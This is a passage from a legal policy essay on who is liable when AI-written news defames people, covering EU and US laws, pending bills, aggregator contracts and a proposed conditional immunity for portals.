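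Article 18 covers removals under a platform's terms, not removals of illegal content, so it does not stop a platform from promptly removing a libel after a complaint. It probably does not cover portals that license articles, even very large ones, because the outlet must be a user of the platform's service, and BNN was arguably a supplier to Microsoft rather than a user.

### EU liability laws that leave out reputation

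In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, a court could, in some circumstances, have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal would not have changed the hosting exemption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

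The new Product Liability Directive survived, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Individuals can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, not for damage to reputation. A company such as Wolf River Electric could not claim at all.

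Its preamble also excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in a 2021 case against an Austrian newspaper publisher. A health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claim over a false accusation in a machine-written article would be even weaker, because the accusation does no physical harm.

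### Bills in Congress

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity for claims involving an online service's own use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill would have made little difference to a portal that copies a supplier's article, because the supplier, not the portal, used the AI. A portal may still have immunity under the material contribution test if its own model faithfully rewords a supplier's false report, and the bill would have ended that protection. It might also have applied to a portal that used a language model to translate a human journalist's libel, even if the translation was perfect.

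Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* objected that the bill defined generative AI so broadly that it would soon cover much of the internet, as companies built such tools into everything. That criticism has held up. The article also argued that by proposing the bill, its sponsors implied that they thought Section 230 did cover AI. This is less convincing, since legislators often pass laws to settle a doubt. The article's main concern was that Google would probably still win a libel suit over an automatic summary, but only after an expensive exchange of evidence. OpenAI's victory over Mark Walters followed that course, and Section 230 played no reported part in it.

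In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a broader proposal, the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the whole provision two years after becoming law. The sponsors hope the deadline will force Congress to agree on a replacement. Without one, a portal would again be subject to the law of the early 1990s, under which CompuServe won and Prodigy lost, although the Constitution would still require claimants to prove fault.

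Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Unlike the EU directive, it counts injury to reputation as harm. It mainly targets companies that build models, so the Ohio dentist could also sue the developer if a model had invented the accusation. A portal that only carried the article would not be the developer, and usually would not be the company using the system.

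Congress has passed none of these bills. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Congress is also considering whether to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would suspend state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A rule about labelling news would probably survive because it concerns the use of AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The effect on state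 law would depend largely on how a final text defined a state AI law. Ordinary libel law is unlikely to count because it applies to everyone, but a statute like California's AB 316 might.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

### California and New York

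Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the AI did not cause it.

A portal sued over a headline its own model wrote therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the software acted autonomously. It can still argue that no employee knew the headline was false, because the actual malice rule comes from the US Constitution and a state cannot abolish it. If the suit is over a supplier's article, the portal can still rely on Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state law.

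The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label at the top of the page for news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, and a spoken notice at the start of audio. Under the bill, the state attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill gives no right to sue to people defamed by an unlabelled article.

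An earlier version also required a person to review AI content before publication, as PYMNTS (2026) reported in February. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* explains that the legislature kept only the labelling rule. The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by 1 October, and no decision has been reported since. If she signs it, the bill will take effect 60 days later.

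The bill requires the "content" to display a label but does not specify who has to add it. It covers anything published, disseminated or accessible in New York, so a supplier and every portal that carries its article could all be responsible. A portal would probably argue that Section 230 bars a state from penalising it for someone else's unlabelled article. The Fifth Circuit's ruling against Texas's monitoring requirement gives that argument some support, but adding a label is a smaller burden than monitoring everything.

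Content that is eligible for copyright needs no label. Since American copyright requires a human author, this exemption is meant to separate articles that people wrote with some help from articles that software wrote. But copyright depends on creative contribution, not accuracy. An editor who substantially rewrote a false court report in a livelier style might make it eligible without checking any facts.

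The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that nobody can tell what "substantially" means, and that newsrooms would have to answer an unsettled copyright question for every article. It predicts that they would label everything or give up AI, and that small outlets would suffer most. Labeling everything is a plausible response, because a label costs almost nothing and a mistake could cost $5,000, but readers would then learn nothing from the labels. The article also argues that the bill conflicts with Supreme Court decisions against government interference in editing.

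Hochul has already vetoed a related bill on similar grounds. The bill, which she rejected on 20 November, would have required generative AI platforms to warn users about possible inaccuracy (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI falsely reported sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. Hochul objected that it would have covered fiction and art as well as factual content, and might have violated free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act covers a narrower range of content, but it regulates the press, which the courts protect strongly.

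The vetoed bill might even have made libel claims harder to win, because a company legally required to warn users could have pointed to that warning whenever its product defamed somebody. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's libel claim, and Google relies on its notices in the Keene case.

### Rules that aggregators set for suppliers

Google has no contract with most of the sites it recommends in Discover or lists in its news results. Since March 2024, its spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. In its news policies, Google asks sites to show dates, authors' names and information about who runs the publication. A site that breaks these rules can drop in the rankings or disappear from Google's results.

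Under these rules, a site can be admitted without having a person check its facts. It can meet the requirement for authors' names by listing real people who did not write the articles, as BNN did when its software put employees' names on stories. The ban on mass production depends on a site's purpose, so it does not clearly cover a supplier that publishes hundreds of court reports a day for people to read.

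MSN and Apple News deal with publishers directly and can set terms for them. Syndication contracts commonly include a warranty, in which the supplier promises that its articles are lawful, and an indemnity, in which it promises to cover the portal's losses if they are not. Microsoft's licence with BNN is not public, so it is unclear what BNN promised.

Neither the warranty nor the indemnity requires anyone to check an article. If the supplier breaches the warranty, the portal can end the contract or claim damages. The indemnity makes the supplier pay the cost of a lawsuit, if it has the money. An American portal with Section 230 protection needs the indemnity mainly to cover its legal fees. More useful terms would name the editor who approves crime stories, require the supplier to keep its sources, and set a deadline for answering complaints.

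American portals can demand such terms without endangering their immunity, as AOL's contract with Matt Drudge showed. European portals have to be more careful, because under the AGCOM ruling a portal could lose the hosting exemption if its contract promises careful supervision and it actually supervises.

### Immunity with conditions

All the measures now in force either add duties alongside immunity or leave immunity unchanged. The bills aimed at Section 230 would remove protection without giving portals a way to regain it. A conditional rule would combine these approaches by letting an aggregator keep its immunity for a supplier's articles only if it vetted the supplier, labelled text that it knew AI had written, and acted on properly supported complaints. An aggregator that failed to do so would not automatically be liable, but it would have to defend itself under ordinary libel law, where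 it could still show that it had not been careless.

In 2017 the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting Section 230 immunity to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. The PACT Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2020, set a much narrower condition: a service would lose immunity if it left up content that a court had found unlawful. The notice rule in American copyright law also makes protection conditional. In the EU, online marketplaces must collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents before letting them sell, but this is a separate duty, not a condition of immunity.

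The strongest argument for conditions is that vetting suppliers is cheap. If an audit costs $10,000 a year, that is less than one cent per article for the supplier in the earlier example, which delivers 100,000 articles a month. Checking each article costs $5. The audit would not need to find a libel to show that a supplier's checks are inadequate. If a supplier publishes 1,000 articles a day and has five editors, each editor has less than two and a half minutes per article in an eight-hour day, which is too little time to check a court report. The portal could work this out from the supplier's daily output and number of editors.

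Vetting would also make it easier for victims to recover damages. A portal could be required to record who owns the supplier, where to serve legal papers and whether the supplier has insurance. The dentist could then sue the supplier, or sue the portal if it had not kept these records. When BNN ignored Dave Fanning's solicitor, he had no assurance that he could sue either the supplier or the portal.

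The conditions would apply only to services that choose or contract with their suppliers. A social network has no practical way to audit millions of users, so it could keep its current protection.

The most serious objection is that the conditions would give the parties more to dispute before a judge could dismiss a case. Currently, a portal can point out that somebody else wrote the article. Under a conditional rule, the dentist could reply that the portal's audit was superficial, and the judge might need to see the audit, the contract and the complaints to decide. After the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, a portal in California that lost this argument could not normally appeal immediately, and a local news app might not be able to afford the rest of the case.

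Congress could reduce the problem by listing exactly which records a portal must keep, so that a judge could verify them quickly. But a precise list encourages companies to do only what it requires, as the tick-box declaration under the Media Freedom Act shows. A vague standard would catch more careless portals but cost careful ones more in legal fees. A short list that includes the number of editors and articles seems a reasonable compromise, because that requirement is hard to meet with paperwork alone. A supplier could lie about the numbers, but the portal would then have a claim against it.

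Making immunity depend on how a portal handles complaints would bring back the risk of collateral censorship. A rule modeled on the Media Freedom Act's 24-hour reply period could limit that risk. A portal would keep its immunity if it forwarded a complaint to the supplier at once, gave the supplier a day to produce its evidence, and removed the article only if the evidence was missing or plainly inadequate.

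The labelling condition is the hardest to defend. It would encourage suppliers to hide their use of AI, and a portal could lose its immunity over a missing label that made no difference to the harm. The free-speech problem would remain even if the label were only a condition of a legal benefit, since courts sometimes strike down conditions that pressure people into speaking. The EU's rule avoids part of this difficulty by not requiring a label once somebody has checked the text. It would be better to base the condition on whether anyone had checked the text, which would also cover careless human writing.

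In Europe, making the hosting exemption depend on vetting would require new legislation, because the AGCOM ruling weighs against it. The EU could extend Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, which covers voluntary searches for illegal content, to platforms that check whether a supplier has editors.
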